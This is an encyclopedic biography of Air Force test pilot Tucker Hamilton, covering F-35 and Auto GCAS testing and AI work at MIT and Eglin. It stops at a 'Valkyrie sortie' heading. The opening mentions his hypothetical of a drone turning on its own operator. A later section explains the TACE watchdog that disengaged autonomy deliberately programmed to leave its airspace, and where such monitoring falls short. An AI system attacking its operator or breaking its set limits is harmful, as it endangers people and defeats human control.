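# Tucker Hamilton, US Air Force test pilot and Chief of AI Test and Operations

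## From the University of Colorado to command of F-35 testing

Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton is an American fighter test pilot who led flight testing of the F-35 and then moved into artificial intelligence. He directed the Air Force's AI unit at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and became the Department of the Air Force's first Chief of AI Test and Operations. He held the last two posts at the same time, according to a photo caption by Eddins (2024) in *AI Test*. Outside aviation, he is best known for a May 2023 talk about a drone that attacks its own operator, which he later called a thought experiment. He has since left the service; BenBella Books' *Tucker Hamilton*, the author page for his 2026 book, describes him as a former Air Force officer.

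Most public detail about his earlier career comes from speaker biographies that he or the Air Force supplied to conference organisers. AFCEA NOVA, the Northern Virginia chapter of a military communications association, posted the fullest one while he was at MIT. Air Force news stories, an accident report and university records confirm the outline and many of the dates, but few of the numbers.

### What test pilots and their commanders do

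In developmental flight test, pilots fly an aircraft before it is cleared for use by combat units. The aircraft may be new, or it may be an old one with a new weapon or software version, and the test pilot's job is to find out whether it works as designed and is safe. Pilots in combat squadrons fly aircraft that have already been cleared, and spend most of their time practising how to fight with them.

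Planners break flight testing into test points. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines these as specific, quantifiable objectives in a flight plan. A typical point fixes a speed, an altitude and a manoeuvre. Instruments record how the aircraft responds, and engineers compare the data with their predictions. If the two agree, the pilot flies a little faster or manoeuvres a little harder on the next point. In University of Colorado Boulder's *From Free-Throws to F-35s* (2018), Hamilton gave an example from the extreme end of this process, a turn at nine times the force of gravity while flying at more than 800 mph at 2,000 feet.

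Different units carry out operational testing afterwards. Their crews use the equipment under realistic combat conditions, and the results help the Pentagon decide whether to buy it at full rate.

In the Air Force, flights make up a squadron, squadrons make up a group, and groups make up a wing. A squadron commander is normally a lieutenant colonel, and in a test squadron is responsible for its people, the safety of its flying and how quickly it completes its test points. Mowry (2013) reported in *461st FLTS gets new boss* that when the 461st Flight Test Squadron at Edwards Air Force Base, California, changed commanders in 2013, the commander of the group above it presided and credited the outgoing commander's tenure with a 40 percent rise in test production over a year and a half. A group commander, normally a full colonel, oversees several squadrons and usually many types of aircraft. The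 53rd Test and Evaluation Group in Nevada, for instance, handles operational testing for 13 types, according to Aerotech News' *53rd TEG Change of Command* (2021).

### Colorado, Eglin, Germany and Afghanistan

Hamilton became an officer through Air Force ROTC, which trains officers at civilian universities. He took ROTC and aerospace engineering classes at the University of Colorado Boulder from his first semester in 1998, and the Air Force commissioned him on the day he graduated in 2002. He did not attend the Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs, although people sometimes describe him as having an Academy background. His biography mentions the Thomas Jefferson Award, a university honour, and the University of Colorado's *Thomas Jefferson Award Past Recipients* lists him as the student recipient for 2002.

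He trained with the Navy and then the Air Force, learned to fly the F-15C, a single-seat air-to-air fighter, and joined a squadron at Eglin. According to the biography, he led four-aircraft formations, ran the office that checks other pilots' flying, and served as assistant weapons officer.

The best independent record of those years is an accident report. On 20 February 2008, Hamilton's F-15C collided with another over the Gulf of Mexico during combat training. The other pilot, First Lieutenant Ali Jivanjee, died, and Hamilton ejected with minor injuries. Investigators attributed the collision to pilot error, finding that both men had failed to clear their flight paths (Air Combat Command, *F-15 Accident Report Released*, 2008). According to a news story from that August, which Fox News (2015) keeps online under a later date, Hamilton had just under the 500 F-15 hours needed to count as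 "experienced" in the aircraft and had by then moved to a non-flying post in Germany.

In that post he was an air liaison officer, a pilot who works with ground forces to plan and direct air support, and acting director of operations for a 54-member squadron. While there he earned a master's degree in aerospace engineering from the University of Tennessee, working on the release of weapons at hypersonic speed, above roughly five times the speed of sound. A weapon has to separate cleanly from the aircraft, but at such speeds the shock waves between the two can pitch it back towards the airframe.

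His next job was in Afghanistan. *MC-12 in Afghanistan*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the MC-12W Liberty as a twin-engine turboprop that sends live video to troops on the ground and collects signals intelligence. The Air Force wanted it quickly. *MC-12 arrives in Afghanistan* (Jung, 2009) reported that the project went from planning to the first aircraft's arrival at Bagram Airfield, on 27 December 2009, in only eighteen months. The 4th Expeditionary Reconnaissance Squadron, an all-volunteer unit, began operations there and flew more than 300 sorties in its first three months.

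Hamilton belonged to the initial cadre. According to the AFCEA NOVA biography, he was the squadron's first flight commander, led 44 airmen, and turned an empty compound into a combat-ready unit in two weeks. He then led a team that set up the second MC-12W squadron in Afghanistan. As chief MC-12 instructor for the campaign, he was tactical leader for more than 200 aircrew and certified 78 of them on their first combat missions in the theatre. Official stories establish the units and dates, but the figures of 44 and 78 are the biography's own.

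IDGA's later *Colonel Tucker “Cinco” Hamilton* also words the claim differently, crediting him with helping to set up the first "Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance squadron in Afghanistan" without naming the aircraft type. The narrower claim, which names it, is preferable. Air Combat Command's *MC-12 begins mission in southern Afghanistan* shows that the Bagram squadron was not even the first MC-12W unit, since one at Balad in Iraq preceded it.

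### Test Pilot School and weapons testing at Eglin

Hamilton was selected for the Air Force Test Pilot School in 2011, according to the university's magazine. He started the course that year, because Mowry (2012), in *TPS graduates receive warm welcome from test pilot legend*, lists him in Class 11B, which graduated on 9 June 2012 after 48 weeks. He may have been selected earlier, since selection boards choose students well in advance. The board that met in August 2011 filled the classes of July 2012 and January 2013, according to Gildea (2012), in *AF announces test pilot school selections*.

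The school teaches flight testing in general, so the magazine's statement that he went to Edwards to become an F-35 test pilot is too narrow. Mowry describes more than 2,500 hours of academics, about 120 of them in the air, and a final exercise in which students plan and run a real test. In one of the four projects in Hamilton's year, students investigated an odd lightening of the rudder forces on the C-12, a small transport. They stuck tufts to the aircraft's fin and filmed them in flight to see how the air moved over the rudder.

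He returned to Eglin to join the 40th Flight Test Squadron, where he flew the F-15C and the two-seat F-15E. The biography lists him as project pilot for eleven programmes and names four weapons: the short-range, heat-seeking AIM-9X and Python-5 missiles, the longer-range, radar-guided AIM-120D missile, and the Small Diameter Bomb II.

The Small Diameter Bomb II is a 250-pound glide bomb with a seeker that can find moving vehicles in bad weather. Its testing started in a laboratory at Eglin, where engineers connect the "smart end" of a weapon to a simulation so that the electronics behave as though they were in flight. According to Church (2015) in *Boom on the Range*, the facility ran about 45,000 simulated engagements a year for all weapons, at roughly $100 each. A single engagement in the air would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

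In the first flight tests, an F-15E released a bomb without a target. The bomb fell clear, opened its wings, flew preprogrammed manoeuvres and arrived at a chosen position, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Big Day for Small Bomb* reported. Next, crews dropped bombs with a working seeker at moving vehicles. These bombs, called guided test vehicles, carried a self-destruct system instead of a warhead. Live drops are difficult at Eglin because people live nearby and the bomb can glide 40 nautical miles. So the testers filmed the angle at which an inert bomb struck, set a live one at the same angle against an identical target, and detonated it on the ground. They saved complete live drops for White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

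In its main attack mode, the Small Diameter Bomb II needed 16 guided-vehicle shots and 6 live-fire shots before the government's confidence trials could start. In 2015 it had completed 12 guided shots and 3 live-fire shots, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2015), which then expected the trials to begin in early 2016. The trials were meant to test the weapon at its limits, in poor weather, at sea and against countermeasures, and the Air Force did not finish them until May 2018. Operational testers released another 59 bombs by December 2019, some of them under GPS jamming, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*. Air Combat Command cleared the weapon for F-15E squadrons in September 2020.

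Hamilton took part in the middle of that sequence. The Air Force Test Center's *Small Diameter Bomb II approved for operational use* says his squadron shared the developmental tests with one other, while separate units did the operational tests. The biography says only that he flew "critical missions", without giving dates or a count. He had moved on to the F-35 years before the bomb reached a combat squadron.

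### Command of F-35 testing

The F-35 has three versions: the A for ordinary runways, the B for short take-offs and vertical landings, and the C for aircraft carriers. The Joint Program Office manages the programme for the services that fly the jet. Hamilton went there from Eglin as Developmental Test Lead and, according to the biography, managed test flight operations for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. In 2016 he became director of operations of the 461st Flight Test Squadron.

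He took command of the squadron on 9 June 2017, which also made him director of the F-35 Integrated Test Force, the joint team of military, civilian and contractor staff around it. *New commander for Joint Strike Fighter squadron* (Thuloweit, 2017) gives this date and explains that the post was vacant because NASA had just picked his predecessor, Raja Chari, for astronaut training. The force had over 800 people according to the biography, and nearly 1,000 according to the university magazine.

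Hamilton was still flying in August 2017, when he and Aaron Frey, a Marine pilot who had gone to middle school with him, took two F-35s over the Pacific for a missile test. One jet fired two missiles and hit two drones, while the other was also armed but did not fire. About 100 people followed the flight from a control room, and the day cost $1 million. In the same years, Hamilton was pushing for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control of a fighter when it is about to hit the ground and steers it away.

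The August flight was part of the last round of air-to-air shots in a series of weapons delivery accuracy tests that ran from July 2013 to December 2017. Each weapon needed several missions, first to get the software right, then for dry runs, and finally for the release. In *F-35 testers wrap up Weapons Delivery Accuracy tests* (Thuloweit, 2017), Hamilton said the force had delivered 55 weapons, not counting the gun. He said that without proof that the bombs went where the pilot wanted, the F-35 was "just an information-gathering system".

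A BAE Systems pilot flew the final flight of the development phase on 11 April 2018 at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, the test force's other site. By then the programme had flown more than 9,200 sorties and completed more than 65,000 test points since 2006, according to the U.S. Navy's *F-35 Completes Comprehensive Flight Test Program* (2018). Hamilton had commanded at Edwards for the last ten months of that period.

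His biography says that he "oversaw the successful completion" of System Development and Demonstration, the formal name of the phase. That is a fair description of the flying at Edwards, but according to the Navy's announcement, the phase itself would formally end only after operational testing and a decision to go into full-rate production, neither of which had happened. The test force had cleared the way for Block 3F, the software version that gave the jet its full planned set of weapons and combat functions.

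In January 2018, GAO counted 966 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35. Of these, 111 were in category 1, which meant they could jeopardise safety, security or another critical requirement. The programme planned to leave at least 25 of the 111 unresolved until after the full-rate production decision. Thomas Christie, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, said in The National Interest's *The F-35 Has 966 "Still-Unresolved Design Flaws* that with such faults outstanding, "development is manifestly not nearly complete".

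Christie has a point about the programme, but the list is poor evidence against the testers, whose job was to find the faults. The Joint Program Office and the services decided which ones to fix and when. How much testing the programme skipped is a better question about the testing itself. At the start of 2017, about 8,300 test points remained. During the year the program office removed about 2,500 as redundant and added 1,179 new ones. About 800 were left in December, so the crews must have flown between 5,000 and 6,200. Program officials told GAO that such cuts are normal near the end of development, but the operational test office warned that they raised the risk of problems turning up later in operational testing.

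The category 1 list shrank quickly before that testing began, partly through reclassification. According to DOT&E, the programme and its stakeholders reviewed 102 open category 1 deficiencies between May and July 2018 and moved many to category 2, leaving 13 in category 1, a number that later rose to 15. Formal operational testing started on 5 December 2018.

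## Automatic ground collision avoidance and Hamilton's part in it

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. The Air Force calls this controlled flight into terrain, and it causes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Hamilton promoted while he commanded F-35 testing at Edwards, is meant to prevent such crashes.

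### How the system works

The F-16 version came first. Skoog described its steps in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* while managing the project for NASA. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the software takes the jet's position from GPS and inertial navigation and collects the map points ahead. It sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest in each distance band, which reduces the terrain to a single profile of height against distance. This is cautious, because a hill slightly to one side is treated as if it were straight ahead.

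The software also continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover at that moment. This differs from the jet's current path, which may point at the ground for long stretches of a normal attack. The predicted recovery consists of a short delay, then the manoeuvre itself, then a straight climb, and its shape depends on the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust. The software does not intervene as long as the predicted recovery clears the terrain profile.

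When the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, described an abrupt roll to upright followed by a nominal 5-g pull until the jet is clear of the terrain, which matches Skoog's slides. Control then returns to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time or pull harder than the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g.

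A simplified example shows how late the recovery can start. Suppose an F-16 is in a steep bank and diving at 30 degrees, at 257 metres per second (500 knots). Gravity works against the 5-g pull and leaves about 4 g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the flight path upwards. The jet then follows an arc with a radius of

257² / 39.2 ≈ 1,680 m,

and levelling out costs 1,680 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 225 m of height. Before pulling, the jet needs about a second to roll upright, and in that second it drops another 257 × sin 30° ≈ 130 m. The recovery therefore has to begin by about 355 m above the ground, when the jet is 2.8 seconds from impact. The example leaves out the moment a real jet needs to build up to 5 g, any change of speed during the pull, and any safety buffer.

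In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the calculation gives about 1,065 m. A fixed trigger altitude that protected the pilot in the steep dive would therefore start the recovery some 700 m too early in the shallow one, so the designers based the trigger on time. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it adopted the automatic recovery but dropped the terrain scan.

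### Why firing early is a failure

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. The second is not to interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

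The system puts preventing collisions last, even though that is its purpose, because pilots switch off automation that keeps interrupting them, as the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* points out, and then it protects nobody. The Air Force had already had this problem with the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the jet had received six different manual warning systems. They often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off, and a warning could not help an unconscious pilot. The accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

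An early automatic recovery is worse than an early warning because it takes control from a pilot who is flying properly. Testers call this a nuisance activation. To find out how late a recovery should start, they had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions, pull up at their own comfort limit, and rate their anxiety then. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that pilots accept a recovery if it is both timely and aggressive. Aggressiveness matters because a gentle pull has to start sooner. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the related point that pilots may dismiss a mild intervention as unnecessary, since they could have waited and pulled harder.

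The comfort limit was about 1.5 seconds. This makes more sense as Skoog's "available reaction time", the time left before a recovery would come too late, than as time to impact. In the dive above, a pilot with 1.5 seconds of available reaction time would pull up at about 550 m. The magazine described the limit as 1.5 seconds from impact, which cannot be right for such a dive, because the jet would then be about 190 m up and would hit the ground even if its wings were already level.

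Burns said the team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, or between roughly 385 and 460 m in the example. Koltai, Ho and colleagues put the trigger itself at 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The accounts conflict, but on either figure the system should not act before a typical pilot would have.

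To test the system, crews had to aim a jet at a mountain. Under Skoog's plan, they simulated every run first and began with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. They then worked down to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. Control room staff monitored altitude, dive angle, bank and speed, and could call an abort. The planned flights covered dives of up to 90 degrees and every attitude from upright to inverted.

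### The F-16 history

Engineers had worked on collision avoidance for decades by then. Skoog counted 22 years of development on a research F-16, with more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight, and the system prevented the loss of that aircraft in 1995. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of what its accident data seemed to show. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that nobody had divided the crashes by hours flown. When he did, he saw that most fighter deaths came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too late.

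The main F-16 tests, known as the Fighter Risk Reduction Project, started in 2009. They ended with a 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (October 2010). Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, while Fabara reports more than 2,000. *Aviation Week* announced an award for the team on 8 March 2011, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *March 8, 2011*.

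More testing followed at Edwards to make the demonstrated system usable by the fleet. The Air Force had expected to equip its newer F-16s, about 640 aircraft, by spring 2014, but Doby (2014) reported in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that it only began that autumn. Older F-16s had analogue flight control computers with no software to modify, so engineers had to design new processor cards for them.

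Because of the delays, fielding had barely started when two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in November and December 2014. The system made its first save that November, during a steep strafing attack.

The Air Force had confirmed four saves by May 2016. Dyer's *Auto GCAS team presented with Collier Trophy* gives a total of seven aircraft and eight pilots saved by June 2019, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives ten aircraft and eleven pilots by July 2020. The latest figure, 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, comes from Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli arm of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. She gave it when she announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения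 с землей*.

A save is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. Shapiro tells of a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had pulled the jet out until they watched the recording from the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of its fleet. If most of the 13 pilots saved were from the Air Force, the system has already saved more people than expected.

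The Air Force is still extending and upgrading the F-16 system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Whether Hamilton helped to develop the F-16 system

The claim that Hamilton worked on Auto GCAS comes mainly from the Royal Aeronautical Society's report on its May 2023 conference, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In it, Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that he had been "involved in the development" of the system for F-16s. The phrase is their summary of his background, so it is unclear how Hamilton himself described his role.

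Hamilton is very unlikely to have had a role in the main tests. The flights were over by October 2010 and the award came in March 2011, but he only started Test Pilot School in 2011, and his earlier posts had all been outside flight test.

A later role is harder to rule out. The 416th Flight Test Squadron at Edwards resumed F-16 testing in autumn 2011, when Hamilton was a student at the same base. But in November 2012 Fabara named Major Kyle Schlappi as the project test pilot, and by then Hamilton had graduated. He next tested F-15s at Eglin, and the biography posted by IDGA mentions no work on Auto GCAS there. However, it credits him with eleven programmes without naming them all, so he could have made a small contribution that it leaves out.

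Lyons and colleagues also cite a 2015 work on Auto GCAS by Richardson, Eger and Hamilton. If that is Tucker Hamilton, he wrote about the system after the F-16 fleet had begun to receive it and before he went to Edwards to test the F-35.

Hamilton came closest to claiming a part in the F-16 work in June 2019, when he told Dyer, "We saw a need to implement Auto GCAS on F-16s years ago". He then credited "the team" with proving the technology and getting it into the jets. He was speaking as a former Edwards commander at an award ceremony that also honoured the 416th, and by "we" he probably meant Edwards. He had used the word that way before, when he said of the base, "we developed it here". The F-35 software built on the F-16 design, so a listener could easily have confused the two systems. Without better evidence, it is safer to credit him with testing and promoting the F-35 system.

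### Getting it into the F-35

The Pentagon once planned to put Auto GCAS on the F-35 in about 2024. In November 2017, five months after taking command of the 461st Flight Test Squadron, Hamilton briefed two California congressmen, Kevin McCarthy and Steve Knight, on the technology. McCarthy, Knight and two colleagues then wrote to Defense Secretary James Mattis, urging him to have the F-35 programme office prioritise it. Casem wrote in *F-35 AGCAS recommended for fielding* (2019) that the congressmen's support helped speed up development by seven years.

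Hamilton was more careful. "I can't say how it played a part", he told Casem, though he thought the two men had helped others make informed decisions. His caution seems right because test flights began in 2018, so engineers had probably done much of the software work before the letter reached Mattis.

The flights started with the F-35A at Edwards. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, Hamilton said the first objective was to do no harm, and that his testers also had to make sure the system had no nuisance problems and worked with the jet's other computers. Raven LeClair, another of the squadron's test pilots, saw the system as a step towards a "combat autopilot" that could dodge incoming threats by itself.

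The wing that included Hamilton's squadron published its technical report in April 2019 and recommended the system for the fleet. Testers at Patuxent River had meanwhile started testing it on the F-35B and then the F-35C. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes one of their flights, in June 2019, when a pilot flew an F-35C low through West Virginia, mainly to check that flying close to the ground set off no false warnings. Installation on the Air Force's F-35As began afterwards, and the programme office estimated that the system would prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of the F-35 fleet.

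Hamilton said fielding came about seven years early, and the announcement of the F-35A installation gave the same figure. Fielding in 2019 would be five years ahead of the 2024 date, but the plan may have slipped to 2026 in the meantime, which would make both figures correct. Hamilton credited the gain to Edwards as a whole, which had pressed the case with combat pilots and the F-35 programme.

The 2018 Robert J. Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation award, recognised this work along with the continuing F-16 installation and progress towards civil use. The 416th and 461st squadrons shared it with NASA, the F-35 programme office, Lockheed Martin and the Defense Safety Oversight Council. Hamilton shared in the team award as commander of the 461st.

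### Why pilots resisted it

Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Robinson and Bridgewater reported Hamilton as saying that pilots resisted because they disliked a system that took control of the aircraft.

Some of the resistance to Auto GCAS came from professional pride. Koltai and colleagues, who studied 15 test pilots with experience of the system, heard of an attitude that "CFIT [controlled flight into terrain] weeds out the weak". Some decision-makers believed that good pilots do not crash and so do not need such a system. Combat equipment also tended to win funding ahead of safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto GCAS as both. The test pilots thought that younger colleagues, who had grown up with automation, accepted it more readily.

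Lyons and colleagues analyzed the same case study and found that the lack of false alarms did the most to change the test pilots' minds. It also helped that the pilots had seen the system work reliably and that the roll and 5-g pull were what they would have done themselves. They could anticipate a recovery by watching two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other. But the interviews are weaker evidence about pilots in combat squadrons, because these test pilots had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years and knew and respected its engineers.

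In *Unlocking the Last 20%* (Hamilton, 2026), Hamilton blames the resistance on ignorance and arrogance and argues for "critical trust" in technology instead, according to a review by Demetris Papadimitropoulos. The talk of weeding out the weak supports the charge of arrogance. But pilots had good reason to expect nuisances after six warning systems had failed to lower the accident rate, and the designers took that objection seriously enough to rank avoiding nuisances above preventing collisions. The Air Force also caused some of the delay by halting the programme after misreading its own accident data.

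Once pilots do trust the system, they may trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues worried that a pilot could use the chevrons to judge how low it was safe to go, and fly more aggressively. Auto GCAS would not catch every mistake, since its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before. When the F-35 flights began, Hamilton also warned that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly every mission as if it were not there.

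## Testing AI pilots at MIT and Eglin

Hamilton came to AI testing at Eglin through a research post at MIT. His squadrons at Eglin tested software that flew for much longer than Auto GCAS, which flies a jet for only a few seconds at a time. Some of the software had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, whereas Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote.

### Director of the AI Accelerator

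Hamilton went to MIT as a fellow of the Air War College, the Air Force's school for senior officers. There he heard about the Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, which pairs military staff with university researchers, and applied to join it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021). He became its military director. The Accelerator had started before he joined, in 2019, under a five-year agreement, as Pittman (2022) reported in *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator names new DAF director*, and its projects began in January 2020.

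His start date is less clear. In January 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine said he had led the unit for "the past two years", which would put him there when the projects began. But his fellowship came between his Edwards command and the new post, and such fellowships normally last an academic year. If he started it in summer 2019, he took over the unit about a year later. AFCEA NOVA listed him as director in 2021, and he was still there on 28 March 2022, when he spoke to students on one of the unit's courses, according to Hanscom Air Force Base's *AI accelerator focuses on education*. Colonel Garry Floyd had succeeded him by that September.

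Hamilton led 12 active-duty troops and four reservists, who worked with about 140 people from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory on ten projects. The computer scientist Daniela Rus directed the university's side. Every project had to have both a military and a civilian use. One was meant to find better ways to schedule training, and another tailored foreign-language lessons to each student. Each service member joined one or two projects, wrote some of the code, and told the researchers how a pilot or other operator would use the result. A C-17 transport pilot, for instance, worked on a project to help student pilots.

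According to Hamilton's biography, the unit was "responsible for delivering AI technology" to the Air Force and Space Force, but most of its work in his time seems to have stayed in research. When Floyd took over, he said the focus until then had been fundamental research, and that he also wanted to prototype and test the discoveries and pass them on to the forces.

The teaching probably reached the services sooner. Under Hamilton, the Accelerator ran courses for generals and squadron commanders, as well as an intensive coding course. It also brought in acquisition managers for four months at a time to write a guide to buying machine learning.

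### Command of the 96th Operations Group

Hamilton took command of the 96th Operations Group from Colonel Doug Creviston on 26 July 2022 (Air Force Test Center, *96th Operations Group change of command*) and handed it to Colonel Lee Bryant on 26 July 2024 (caption in Eglin Air Force Base, *96th Operations Group Change of Command*, 2024). The group included the 413th and 417th Flight Test Squadrons and the 40th, where he had tested weapons a decade earlier.

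The group tests bombs and missiles on F-15s, F-16s, A-10s and several types of helicopter, first in laboratories and eventually in open-air flights. It also tests special operations aircraft, such as the CV-22 tiltrotor and the AC-130 gunship, and oversees flight testing for Big Safari, a programme for acquiring aircraft quickly. Hamilton apparently kept flying while he ran the group. His Eglin-era biography, posted by IDGA, adds the F-15EX, the newest F-15, to the aircraft types listed in his MIT-era biography.

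Official figures do not support the phrase "largest flight test organization", which Hamilton's publisher uses in describing his career. Air Force Test Center's *96th Test Wing*, a fact sheet from the month he took over, lists 20 modified test aircraft, 724 square miles of land range and about 120,000 square miles of airspace over the Gulf for the wing above his group. It describes Eglin as the Defense Department's "second largest test and training complex". The wing also led more than 19,000 people and had an annual budget of over $630 million, but those figures cover its work as host of the whole base, including its hospital and fire service. The fact sheet gives no headcount for Hamilton's group. The group was one of the Air Force's main flight test groups and may have been the largest by some measure, but nobody has specified the measure.

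### Chief of AI Test and Operations

The earliest known use of Hamilton's other title, Chief of AI Test and Operations, is in Eglin Air Force Base's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort*, about a meeting on 28 February 2023. The Air Force does not appear to have published an order or announcement creating the post, so it is unclear who created it, whom Hamilton answered to in that role, and whether it came with staff or money. Official releases treated it as a job for the whole Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, but the only people and aircraft he is known to have controlled were those he commanded at Eglin.

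A study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI as rigorously as its other weapons, Federal News Network reported. The Air Force therefore had work for a chief of AI test and operations, though the post may have been unrelated to the study.

There is some evidence that the post carried little authority outside Eglin. *The AI Test Force*, Prince's 2024 survey of the Air Force Test Center's AI work, quotes the centre's commander, the head of the Test Pilot School and a squadron commander, but doesn't mention Hamilton or his post. This evidence is weak because Prince wrote mostly about Edwards, and the same magazine interviewed Hamilton separately for Eddins's *At Altitude*.

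Hamilton still held the title on 16 January 2024, when he spoke on a webcast that Air Force Times covered in *How will AI drive defense tech and priorities in the coming years?* He probably gave it up when he left his command that July. The Air Force does not seem to have named a successor.

### The Osprey flights and the watchdog

The February 2023 meeting was about the Autonomy, Data and AI Experimentation proving ground (ADAx), which Eglin was setting up to flight-test autonomy quickly. Hamilton said at the meeting that he wanted units to try out ideas without standard military processes slowing them down. The 96th Test Wing led ADAx, a venture of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm.

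Its first autonomous flight took place on 20 July 2023 at Duke Field, north of the main base. The aircraft was an Osprey MK III, a seven-foot, 50-pound drone. Human operators launched it and then switched control to the onboard autonomy. DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service, reported five flights over three days, totalling 2.7 hours.

The testers wanted to check safety software called Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE). An autonomy program normally works out where an aircraft should go and sends commands to the autopilot, which carries them out. TACE sits between the two, monitoring the commands and passing the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy program. Before a flight, the testers set limits, such as the edges of a permitted area. If the aircraft is about to break one, TACE disengages the program and sends the aircraft to a safe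 point.

For these flights, the programmers deliberately programmed the autonomy to leave its airspace, because software that worked correctly would never have triggered the watchdog. TACE stopped the autonomy each time.

On these flights, the autonomy headed for the boundary every time, as its programmers intended, and separate watchdog software stopped it. Hope Seck's Sandboxx article, *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, presented the flights as a test of whether the onboard AI would respect the rules or follow its orders. Seck described the watchdog correctly but wrongly concluded that "Its AI made the right decision". It is also unclear whether the autonomy was machine-learned.

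This arrangement lets engineers test an AI pilot without understanding or trusting it, provided they trust the watchdog, which is much simpler. But a boundary is an easy rule to enforce, because the watchdog needs only the aircraft's position, its heading and the location of the line. A rule against attacking the wrong target would be far harder to write, since the watchdog would have to recognise the target. The Osprey flights are good evidence that TACE can keep a small drone inside a box, but they were not meant to test anything harder.

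TACE can also give the autonomy a false picture of its surroundings. Testers can use this to stage a realistic situation without endangering the aircraft.

All of this originated outside Hamilton's organisation. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory in Maryland, developed TACE, and a test team at Edwards flew it in February 2019 (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). Riley Livermore, the team's autonomy lead, later became ADAx's experimentation lead at Eglin. AFWERX paid for the Osprey flights, the Air Force Research Laboratory prepared the aircraft, and operators from the 416th Flight Test Squadron at Edwards launched and recovered it.

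Two of Hamilton's units also took part. The 413th Flight Test Squadron ran the test, and the 96th Operations Support Squadron arranged for the drone to fly while crewed aircraft were using the airfield. DVIDS quotes Hamilton saying "This event is about bringing the Eglin enterprise together", but he had said this about the February meeting. The test wing's writers reused the quotation that October for a different test. The quotation is not evidence that he attended the flights or directed them himself.

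Near Earth Autonomy, ADAx's first outside developer, flew an eight-foot drone in the October test. The drone ran its complex autonomy on one computer and its safety-critical software on another. By then ADAx could take a contractor's test plan to flight in as little as six weeks, according to King in *AI, autonomy proving ground hosts first 3rd-party developer*.

ADAx has continued since Hamilton left. In August 2025 the Osprey flew with another developer's software for the first time, as King (2025) reported in *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*. The software estimated the drone's position without GPS, which an enemy can jam or fake. AFWERX now runs "fly-offs" of this kind, which give small companies an official Air Force test report without their paying for the testing.

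### The Valkyrie sortie

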